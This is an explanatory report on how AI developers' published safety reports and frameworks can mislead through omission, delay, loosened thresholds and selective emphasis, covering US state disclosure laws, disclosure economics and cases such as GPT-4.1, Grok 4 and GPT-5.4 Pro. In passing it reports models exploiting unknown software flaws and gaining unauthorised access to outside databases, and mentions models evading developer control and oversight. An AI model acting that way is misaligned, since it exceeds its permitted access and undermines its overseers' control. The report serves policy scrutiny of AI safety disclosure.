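# Omission, delay and strategic framing in AI developers' self-reported safety information

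## What AI developers publish about safety, and what they have promised

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of AI models comes from AI developers, the companies that train and release them. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publishes a document around the release of a new model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the precautions it took. Governments, journalists, customers and researchers rely on these documents because few of them can examine a model as closely as its developer can. The practice began as a research custom. In 2023 the largest American developers promised the White House they would publish such reports, and since January 2026 California has required them by law for frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

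A developer can mislead readers in a safety document without writing anything untrue. It can leave out a test, publish weeks after releasing the model, change the threshold for what counts as dangerous, or put the reassuring results first. People disagree about how often this happens and how an outsider could tell. Much of that disagreement depends on what each kind of document is for and exactly what developers have promised to put in it.

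### Cards, reports and frameworks

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card, a short sheet on which the makers of a trained model would state what the model was for, how well it performed and for which groups of people it performed worse. The later system card is usually longer and also covers the software around the model, such as filters that block certain requests. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023 that included tests for dangerous abilities, and other developers followed. Developers use the names loosely. Google issues model cards and technical reports, while OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards, some of which run to more than two hundred pages. "Safety report" is a convenient term for all of these.

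A safety report covers one model, while a safety framework is a standing policy for all of a developer's frontier models. It lists the dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what the developer will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each framework centres on thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will add stronger protections, delay a release or stop.

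Suppose a hypothetical developer, Alder, sets a threshold in its framework under which a model reaches the "high" level for cyberattacks once it can break into an ordinary company's network without human help. To check for this, Alder's staff design a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether the model could carry out a serious harm or give real help with one. They build twenty mock networks and decide that breaking into five will count as reaching the level. They then give the new model hacking tools and one day on each network, and it breaks into seven. The framework now requires Alder to add safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk. Alder trains the model to refuse requests for attacks, sets up a second program to watch accounts for signs of hacking, and tightens security around the model's files so that thieves cannot copy them. A committee of senior staff decides that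 the remaining risk is acceptable. Alder releases the model and summarizes this process in a few paragraphs of the model's system card.

Alder's own staff made every choice, including the wording of the threshold, five break-ins rather than three, a day rather than a week, and how much of this to publish.

### The voluntary promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, and to publish a report on each significant new public model. Each report would cover the model's capabilities and limits and the safety evaluations the company had run, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it could responsibly disclose them. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall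 than the best models then available, such as GPT-4. No one could enforce the commitments directly, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, went further in two respects. More developers signed, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, and each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories agreed to assess risks across a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system". They were much more guarded about outside involvement. Their assessments were to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", and they would explain "how, if at all, external actors" took part in judging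 the risks, so a company that involved nobody could keep that promise by saying so. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which each company would set for itself.

Two weeks later a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only "weak obligations" to share it. A committee analysis in the California State Assembly quoted the letter in support of SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to set up safety programmes before training models that cost at least $100 million in computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a law that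 requires more disclosure but less prevention than SB 1047 would have.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers may sign as a way of showing that they meet those duties. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to writing a safety framework and, for each covered model, a report on the risks and safeguards. They send the full report to the Commission's AI Office but publish only a summary, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Office may therefore have a much fuller account of a model than the developer publishes on its website.

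### What three American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law to make these practices mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since copied most of its text.

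The state laws apply to few companies. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more obligations. The other two states use the same figures. The European threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, so it covers more models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models had passed the American threshold by July 2026, though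 analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm reads the laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

A large frontier developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The statute lists ten topics for it. They include:

- how the developer sets its thresholds and assesses models against them;
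- what safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how it manages the risks of its own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The Act prescribes the topics a developer's framework must cover, but it sets no thresholds and requires no particular test, leaving those choices to the developer. It goes beyond the Seoul promise by making compliance a legal duty, so a developer that breaks its own published rules breaks the law. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague rules. Critics have already alleged breaches. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and may change it at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

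The second document is a "transparency report", which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must list seven things: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns danger, and only large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer may put all of this in its system card, an older kind of document that can now also meet a legal requirement.

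Several definitions limit what a reader can expect to find. "Catastrophic risk" covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model involved must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore omit its chatbot's effect on suicidal teenagers without leaving a gap in its reporting on catastrophic risk.

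"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that only the developer's own staff use can therefore run for months with no public report. For this internal use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

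New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which became law on 19 December 2025, originally differed markedly from California's law in its definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Some differences of wording remain in the amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" them. In New York, a developer needs the agreement of the state's new AI office to report on internal use less often than every three months. That office can also make rules requiring further publication, which could matter more than the statute's wording.

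Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The lists of required contents in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are almost word for word the same as California's. The legislators added a yearly independent audit and a requirement that the risk summaries be machine-readable, so that others can check claims about models more easily. Frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028, but the clause on transparency reports has no date of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Act's general start date as 1 January 2027, which suggests that at least the basic report is due then. It is less clear when the risk summaries are due, because they describe assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until a year later.

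| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Safety framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Report on each new model due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No separate date; Act starts 1 January 2027 |
| How the framework treats its topics | How the developer "approaches" them | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How the developer "approaches" them |

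Of the three states' publication duties, only California's are in force for models released before the end of 2026. A developer that satisfies one state's law will have little trouble satisfying the others. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, released a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of it. In December 2025, however, the White House directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state laws, although it is unclear whether the commission could do that without an act of Congress.

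### Why governments treat the reports as early warning

A developer sees a new capability before anyone else does. In the invented case, Alder's staff knew about the seven break-ins before any customer had used the model. Regulators and outside researchers could then have learned of them only from Alder or from someone it had given access. If the company reports them promptly, officials can warn hospitals and banks, and software makers can repair the weaknesses the model exploited. If it doesn't, they may first learn of the capability when someone uses it in an attack.

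*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that there was a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" from the most advanced AI systems. They acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They also acknowledged that smaller developers or less advanced models might one day pose catastrophic risks that the Act does not cover.

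The Carnegie writers explain the case for relying on companies, instead of writing safety rules for them, with an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. It leaves frontier developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. The writers call this "trust but verify", an approach that an expert group first set out in a report for Newsom. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar judgement in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

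SB 53 relies more on trust in developers than on verification. A large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but the Act does not require it to use any. The state receives confidential summaries and reports of serious incidents, but the Act does not give it the model to test, and only Illinois will require audits. For now, the reliability of any warning the state receives depends mostly on the developer's own account. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers partly accept this point, writing that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. One of them has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

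### Omission, delay, changed thresholds and selective emphasis

Such an account can fail as a warning in several ways.

- **Omission** is leaving out information that a reader would need in order to judge the risk, whether a single result or a whole report.
- **Delay** is publishing the information after the time when it could have affected a decision, most often after the model's release.
- **Changed thresholds** are cases in which a developer rewrites the level that calls for safeguards, or reads the old wording in a new way, so that the same finding no longer has the same consequence.
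- **Selective emphasis** is giving the reassuring findings the prominent places and the worrying ones little room, although both are in the document.

None of these requires a false statement, and none proves bad intent. For example, Alder could report seven break-ins out of twenty without mentioning that its staff had switched off half of the model's tools. It could also post the card three weeks after the release, raise the bar from five break-ins to ten before the next model, and open its summary with the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The three states forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well as false ones, but they exempt those that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

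Alder might also have decent reasons for all these choices. Publishing the full set-up of a hacking test can help hackers, which is one reason the statutes allow redactions. A system card may be late because staff found a fault in a test and reran it. The mock networks may have turned out to be much easier to enter than real ones, so that five break-ins showed less hacking ability than Alder had thought, and a framework that Alder must review every year will change as the company learns. Most readers of a system card are customers, who may well want to know about refusals first.

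## How much a developer's own report can tell an outsider

Alder's late card and raised bar might have had innocent causes, and an outsider usually cannot find out whether they did. But the outsider can still ask how often a developer with a safe model would have published this card on this day, and how often a developer with a dangerous model would have. If the answers are about the same, the card is useless as evidence. The more the answers differ, the more the card should change the outsider's estimate of the danger. The size of that change is the card's "signal value". A missing report can have signal value too, and economists have a well-developed theory of that case, mostly about salesmen and company accounts.

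### What one reassuring result is worth

Suppose a reader, before seeing anything from Alder, thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning that it can break into an ordinary company's network without human help. Alder runs one test. A safe model gets a reassuring result 90% of the time, and a dangerous model gets one 20% of the time, perhaps because the staff gave it too few hours or poor tools. These numbers are invented, and the real ones for a frontier model are very hard to estimate.

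Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. Of these, 40 dangerous models (20% of 200) and 720 safe ones (90% of 800) would get reassuring results. If Alder publishes a reassuring result, its model is one of those 760, so the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 40/760, or about 5%. The other 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones would get worrying results, so if Alder publishes a worrying result, the chance rises to 160/240, or about 67%.

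The likelihood ratio is a shorter way to do the same sum. It is the chance of getting a result from a dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from a safe one. For the reassuring result it is 20/90, or 0.22, and for the worrying one 80/10, or 8. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, then gives:

odds of danger after the result = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

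A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of 0.056, the same 5% chance, and multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, the same 67% chance. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Readers who disagree about the model can still agree on the ratio, which measures only the strength of the evidence. After Alder's reassuring result, the same ratio would take someone who started at 50% to 18%, and someone who started at 5% to about 1%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved more generally that one piece of news is more favourable than another, whatever the reader believed beforehand, exactly when the likelihood ratios favour it in every comparison between a better and a worse possibility.

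To use the formula, a reader needs the test's miss rate, which is how often a dangerous model would get a reassuring result. If a card gives only a score, the reader has to guess the miss rate. Suppose the reader suspects that Alder switched off half of the model's tools, and thinks the miss rate is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. The average is 40%, so 80 dangerous models get reassuring results alongside the 720 safe ones. The chance of danger is then 10% instead of 5%, even though Alder's published score is the same.

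### Picking the best result, or moving the bar

Now suppose Alder runs three independent tests, each as accurate as the one above, and publishes only the best result. A dangerous model has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of getting a worrying result in all three, so 49% of the time Alder has a reassuring result to publish. For a safe model the figure is 99.9%. Of the 1,000 models, about 98 dangerous ones and 799 safe ones get a reassuring card, so the chance that a model with a reassuring card is dangerous is 98/897, or about 11%.

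That 11% is the right answer for a reader who knows that the result is the best of three. A reader who takes it for the only test will arrive at 5%, and will underestimate the danger by half. The more tests Alder runs, the less its best result means:

| Independent tests run | Dangerous models with at least one reassuring result | Safe models with at least one | Chance of danger after Alder publishes only the best |
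|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 11% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 18% |

With ten tests, the reader has learned almost nothing. Almost any model will do well on one test out of ten.

An outsider would have learned much more from all three results than from the best one alone. The chance that the model is dangerous is below 1% if all three results are reassuring, 9% if one is worrying, and 78% if two are. A card that shows only the best result looks the same in all three cases. Drug companies have often chosen which trials to publish in the same way.

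Milgrom analysed a similar situation, in which a salesman has several facts about a product and the buyer has time to take in only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer expects this and assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one shown, but can do so only by knowing how many facts there were. Milgrom mentions the case in which the number varies and the buyer cannot check it, but leaves it for others to analyse. A reader of a system card is often in that position. If Alder is equally likely to have run one test or three, the calculation gives about 8%, but the reader needs some basis for assuming the two are equally likely.

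This example assumes that the tests are independent. If the same staff run three tests on the same mock networks, the tests will tend to err together. Three tests that always agreed would give no more evidence than one, and picking the best would do no harm. The true figure for most sets of three therefore lies somewhere between 5% and 11%.

Loosening the threshold has a similar effect, even with only one test. Say Alder raises the number of break-ins that counts as worrying, so that 98% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones now pass. Of the 1,000 models, 784 safe and 120 dangerous ones pass, so a model that passes has a 120/904, or about 13%, chance of being dangerous. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.22 to 0.61.

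Alder may have had a legitimate reason for the change. Under the old bar, 80 safe models out of 800 failed, and each false alarm could mean a needless delay. Under the new bar, only 16 fail. But the new bar also lets through three times as many dangerous models, and a reader who sees only the word "passed" on two successive cards will not notice the difference.

A developer that sets its own thresholds can gain by loosening them, even when it announces the change and its readers understand it. Suppose a large customer will use any model with less than a 15% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes has a 5% chance of being dangerous under the old threshold and a 13% chance under the new one, so the customer accepts it either way. The customer knows about the change and calculates the risk correctly. Yet out of every 1,000 models, it now accepts 904 instead of 760, including 120 dangerous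 ones instead of 40.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

So far Alder has always published something. If it publishes nothing, a trusting reader would usually be wrong to leave the estimate at 20% on the grounds that no evidence has arrived. Two economists, working separately, explained why in 1981.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples as an example. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. They can count the apples after the sale, so the seller does not dare to lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should expect a box with no label to be empty.

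The same argument applies to safety results. Suppose three developers have each tested a new model. Readers know that the three results imply a 5%, a 40% and a 60% chance of danger, but not which developer has which result. Each developer wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible. It can publish its result or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

If all three stay silent, readers' best estimate for each is the average, 35%. This makes the developer with the 5% result look much worse than it is, so it publishes. Readers now know that a silent developer has one of the other two results, and they raise their estimate to 50%. That is worse than the 40% developer's actual result, so it publishes too. Only the developer with the 60% result is still silent, so readers can work out its result and it gains nothing by withholding it. Economists call this process unravelling.

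Milgrom proved that every firm in effect discloses everything, however many types of firm there are. A firm can always publish everything, so it will never choose a silence or a vague statement that leaves readers with a worse opinion of it than the truth would. Readers therefore underrate no firm. But sensible readers are right on average, so they could overrate some firms only if they underrated others. Since they underrate none, their opinion of every firm must match the truth.

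Milgrom's buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the seller is hiding is as bad as the seller's statements allow. This follows from supposing that a seller with anything better to show would have shown it, and does not require the buyer to think that sellers are wicked.

Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. In Grossman's model it adds nothing, because buyers' suspicion already forces the seller to reveal everything. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same customers again, a case Grossman chose because the temptation to hide information is strongest there. A frontier developer releases several AI models a year to many of the same customers, so it should be less tempted. If Grossman's model described AI companies well, California could have banned false statements without requiring reports and still expected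 developers to disclose the same information.

### Where the unravelling stops

The unravelling argument does not describe AI developers that well. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) give the conditions for full unravelling. The market must know that the firm has the information, disclosure must cost nothing, and others must be able to verify what the firm discloses. Readers must also infer that anything the firm withholds is unfavourable. Each condition can fail for an AI developer, and what stays hidden depends on which one fails.

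A developer that reports no result may not have one. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers withhold information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One of his explanations is that investors cannot tell whether the manager has the information. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and look the same to investors as a manager with no news.

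Suppose a fourth developer, which has not tested its model, joins the three above. Readers who knew it had not tested would put its chance of danger at the average, 35%. The developers with the 5% and 40% results still publish. The developer with the 60% result and the untested one stay silent, so readers put the chance of danger for each at the average of 60% and 35%, which is 47.5%. Silence therefore helps the developer with the 60% result, but the untested developer is worse off because readers suspect it of hiding a bad result.

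A developer that has run no tests cannot prove that it has nothing to report. Milgrom concedes that the full-disclosure result depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A developer can prove that it ran a test by producing the logs, but it is much harder to prove that nobody in the company ran another one. Because outsiders cannot easily tell whether other tests were run, a developer also has a reason to avoid tests whose results it might have to explain.

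Timing makes a developer's report even harder to interpret. Guttman and colleagues point out that a manager who has one piece of news and may soon receive another has to consider what the second might bring when deciding whether to disclose the first now. Alder's staff might hold back a worrying result for a fortnight because a better-designed test is under way. An outsider couldn't tell from the delay whether they were being careful or hoping for a more favourable result.

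Disclosure also has drawbacks. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, everyone knows that the manager is informed, but publishing carries a fixed cost, usually understood as the harm done when competitors read the information. For an AI developer, disclosure takes staff time and gives rivals hints about how it trains its models, and publishing a detailed hacking test may help hackers.

Suppose that publishing hurts each of the three developers as much as a 15-point rise in readers' estimate of the danger. The developer with the 5% result still publishes, because 5 plus 15 is 20, far below the 50% that readers assign to silence. The developer with the 40% result stays silent, because 40 plus 15 is 55. Readers correctly put the danger from a silent developer at 50%, up from the 35% they began with, but they can't tell whether its result is middling or bad. In this example, a harm of less than 10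 points would not have stopped the unravelling. A developer that gives this harm as its reason for silence therefore needs to show that the harm is large, and the argument is much more persuasive for withholding how a test is done than for withholding its score.

Some claims are too vague for anyone to check. One of Grossman's examples is a doctor who tells a patient, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". The patient can look up the doctor's medical school and malpractice suits, but can't verify "best". A developer's claim that "Our safeguards are robust" has much the same problem. By contrast, "The model broke into seven of twenty mock networks" can be checked, at least by someone with the model, the networks and the same tools.

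Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that nobody can verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who published the standard analysis in 1982, found that cheap talk can carry some information, but only as much as the shared interests of the two sides allow. In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, which could represent a model's safety, with 1 the safest. The speaker knows the number. The listener wants to estimate it correctly, but the speaker wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount.

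If the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 above the true number, the most informative arrangement has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The listener estimates the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for the lower message and 0.65 for the higher one. The cutoff is 0.3 because a speaker with that number wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, and so has no preference between the messages. If the speaker tried to give exact figures, the listener would discount them as exaggerations. When the speaker wants an estimate that is too high by 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing from what the speaker says.

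Developers share some interests with their readers. A disaster with its own model would be very bad for Alder, so even its vaguest assurances carry some weight. That weight is limited because Alder also wants customers and investors. The state laws against materially misleading statements make lying riskier, but they are hard to apply to words such as "robust", which a company can defend as an opinion held in good faith.

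Grossman's partial remedy is a warranty. Buyers who cannot verify how well a car is built can easily verify that it has broken down, so a seller of good cars can offer a full warranty, and buyers can treat the lack of one as a bad sign. Warranties work less well for frontier models, because a catastrophe may be so rare that a dangerous model goes years without causing one, and so large that no company could pay for the damage.

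### Readers who trust too much

Unravelling depends on readers being sceptical of silence, and real people may not be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game between senders and receivers. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to the receiver or stay silent, but could not misstate it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for guesses closer to the true number, while senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the number was.

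The game meets every condition for unravelling that depends on the rules. The receiver knows that the sender has the number, showing it is free, and any number shown is true. In theory, senders should show any number from 2 upwards, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would instead guess 3, the average of the five numbers. If all receivers did that, senders with a 4 or a 5 would show it, and the others would have nothing to gain from showing theirs. The hidden numbers would then average 2.

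The players did not behave as the theory predicted. Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. When Jin and colleagues asked the players what they believed, senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. So senders generally withheld numbers because they expected receivers to be trusting, and they were mostly right. Without repeated feedback on how they had done, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, both in their guesses and in their stated beliefs.

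A laboratory game with five numbers is much simpler than a system card, and some readers of system cards are specialists who are suspicious by profession. But the game was easier than real life in one way, because senders never had an innocent reason to stay silent. The finding about feedback is the most worrying for AI. Players can discover what silence usually means if they learn the true number after each round, but readers of safety reports seldom learn whether a model with a missing report was dangerous, so they have few chances to discover what a missing report usually means.

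### What a missing report should do to the estimate

In Alder's single test, with the old threshold and a 20% chance of danger beforehand, 160 dangerous and 80 safe models out of 1,000 have worrying results. If Alder publishes every reassuring result but withholds half of the worrying ones, 80 dangerous and 40 safe models have no report. Readers who know this policy can infer that a model with no report has a 67% chance (80 in 120) of being dangerous, the same as a model with a published worrying result.

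The share of worrying results that Alder withholds makes no difference. If it withheld a tenth of them instead of half, the missing reports would come from 16 dangerous models and 8 safe ones, so the dangerous share would still be 67% (16/24). As long as worrying results are the only reason reports go missing, a missing report is as strong evidence of danger as a published worrying result.

Suppose 30% of reports also go missing for innocent reasons, such as illness, a faulty test or a slow legal review, whatever the result. That removes the reports on 60 dangerous models and 240 safe ones. Of the remaining 140 dangerous models, 80% have worrying results, and Alder withholds half of those, or 56. Of the remaining 560 safe models, 10% have worrying results, and Alder withholds half of those, or 28. Reports are then missing for 116 dangerous models and 268 safe ones, so the chance that a model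 with a missing report is dangerous is 116/384, or about 30%.

Alder is as willing as before to hide a bad result, but a missing report now raises the reader's estimate by only 10 points instead of 47. Even if Alder withheld every worrying result, the estimate would reach only 37%. Rather few innocent gaps are enough to do most of the damage:

| Reports missing for innocent reasons | Chance of danger when a report is missing |
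|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 23% |

Routine lateness therefore hides deliberate delay. If developers often publish their cards some weeks after the model, readers can infer very little from a card that is missing on release day, and a developer with something to hide can wait along with the others. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a disorganised company gives itself and its competitors the same cover as a company that delays on purpose. But if a developer has always published on time, readers will notice the first missing card and are right to be alarmed by it.

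A firm deadline is useful even when the reports contain little of interest. California requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a model, which gives them a reason to eliminate innocent delays. With fewer innocent delays, the remaining gaps are more informative, even if no official reads the reports.

Innocent delays may be partly related to danger. A more capable model takes longer to test, and its results may need more checking before publication. If 40% of reports on dangerous models and 25% of reports on safe ones were missing for innocent reasons, a missing report would raise the estimated chance of danger to about 36%, although the total number of innocent gaps would be slightly smaller than before. Lateness would then be a mild warning even if no developer were concealing anything.

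Harmless explanations for a missing report also become less likely as time passes. Suppose 30% of reports are missing for innocent reasons on release day, but only 5% after three months, because the slow ones have arrived. A reader who still has no report should raise their estimate from 30% to 52%. By then, however, customers have been using the model for three months.

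## Checking that a report exists and covers the model in use

Before a missing report can count as evidence of danger, someone has to confirm that it is missing. This takes some care because developers release several models on one day under similar names, publish one document for a whole family, and change a model without renaming it. For example, OpenAI released two models under the name GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 system card covers only one of them. Someone who searches for the card will find it and could easily overlook this.

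To match a release to its report, a reader needs the exact name in the announcement, the release date, and the way people access the model, such as through a chatbot, a download of its files, or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). The reader then checks whether the report gives separate test results under that exact name. If Alder announces "Alder 4" and "Alder 4 Max" and its report has results only for Alder 4, then Alder 4 Max has no report, even if the report's title is "The Alder 4 family". A reader might still learn a good deal about Alder 4 Max from the results for Alder 4, depending on how the two differ. Developers have given several reasons for thinking that a related report, or none, is enough.

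### Releases without a report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3. OpenAI released o3 with a system card two days after GPT-4.1.

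This argument holds for dangerous capabilities. If o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at everything that matters for building weapons or breaking into networks, and o3 stayed below the danger thresholds, then GPT-4.1 must be below them too. But a weaker model can still refuse fewer harmful requests or be easier to trick, and o3's card doesn't show whether this is true of GPT-4.1. Within days of GPT-4.1's release, Owain Evans, who studies how narrow training can spoil a model's wider behaviour, reported that it behaved badly more often than the older GPT-4o when both had extra training on insecure code. In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it also opened a web page of safety scores that included the model's results on harmful requests and on attempts to get round its rules. The page filled part of the gap a month late, covering the model's behaviour but not its dangerous capabilities.

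Whether OpenAI broke a promise over GPT-4.1 depends on what "frontier" means. GPT-4.1 easily qualifies if the standard is the best models of July 2023, when OpenAI made its commitments to the White House. If the standard rises as models improve, it doesn't qualify, because OpenAI's own reasoning models were already ahead of it. California has since replaced the word with a computing threshold, which would settle such arguments if developers published how much computing they used. Most don't, so an outsider often can't tell whether the law requires a report for a given model.

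xAI could not have used OpenAI's excuse for Grok 4. It launched the model on 9 July 2025, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, presented it as the smartest AI in the world. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, but it published no safety report at the launch, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly for that. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4. Outsiders then knew that the tests had taken place but not how the model had done. xAI did eventually publish a model card, dated 20 August, with results from tests on biology, chemistry and hacking.

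A claim that a model has no safety report needs a date, because the developer may publish one later. Grok 4 had no model card for six weeks after its release. Someone who finds the card now may never learn of the delay, while people still repeat the complaint from July 2025 as if xAI had never published one.

### A report on a sibling

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and far more expensive version for people who want the best possible performance on hard tasks. The system card covers only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that this left out the version that mattered most. OpenAI's announcement gave Pro's scores on several tests of general ability. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Pro scored 83.3%, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's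 Claude Opus 4.6. Mahajan and the co-author judged from these results that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of work that bear on catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. They found no public safety results for it.

They had noticed the gap by accident. While testing another model, they meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier release, on a set of biology research questions called LAB-Bench. They ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead, which cost them $6,000, and its scores were surprisingly high. On questions about reading scientific figures, it did about as well without software tools as Opus 4.6, released eight weeks later, did with them. When they looked for an official score to compare with their own, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

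Mahajan and the co-author did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI runs filters that block requests about weapons. They worried more about the precedent and about researchers underestimating what the best available system could do.

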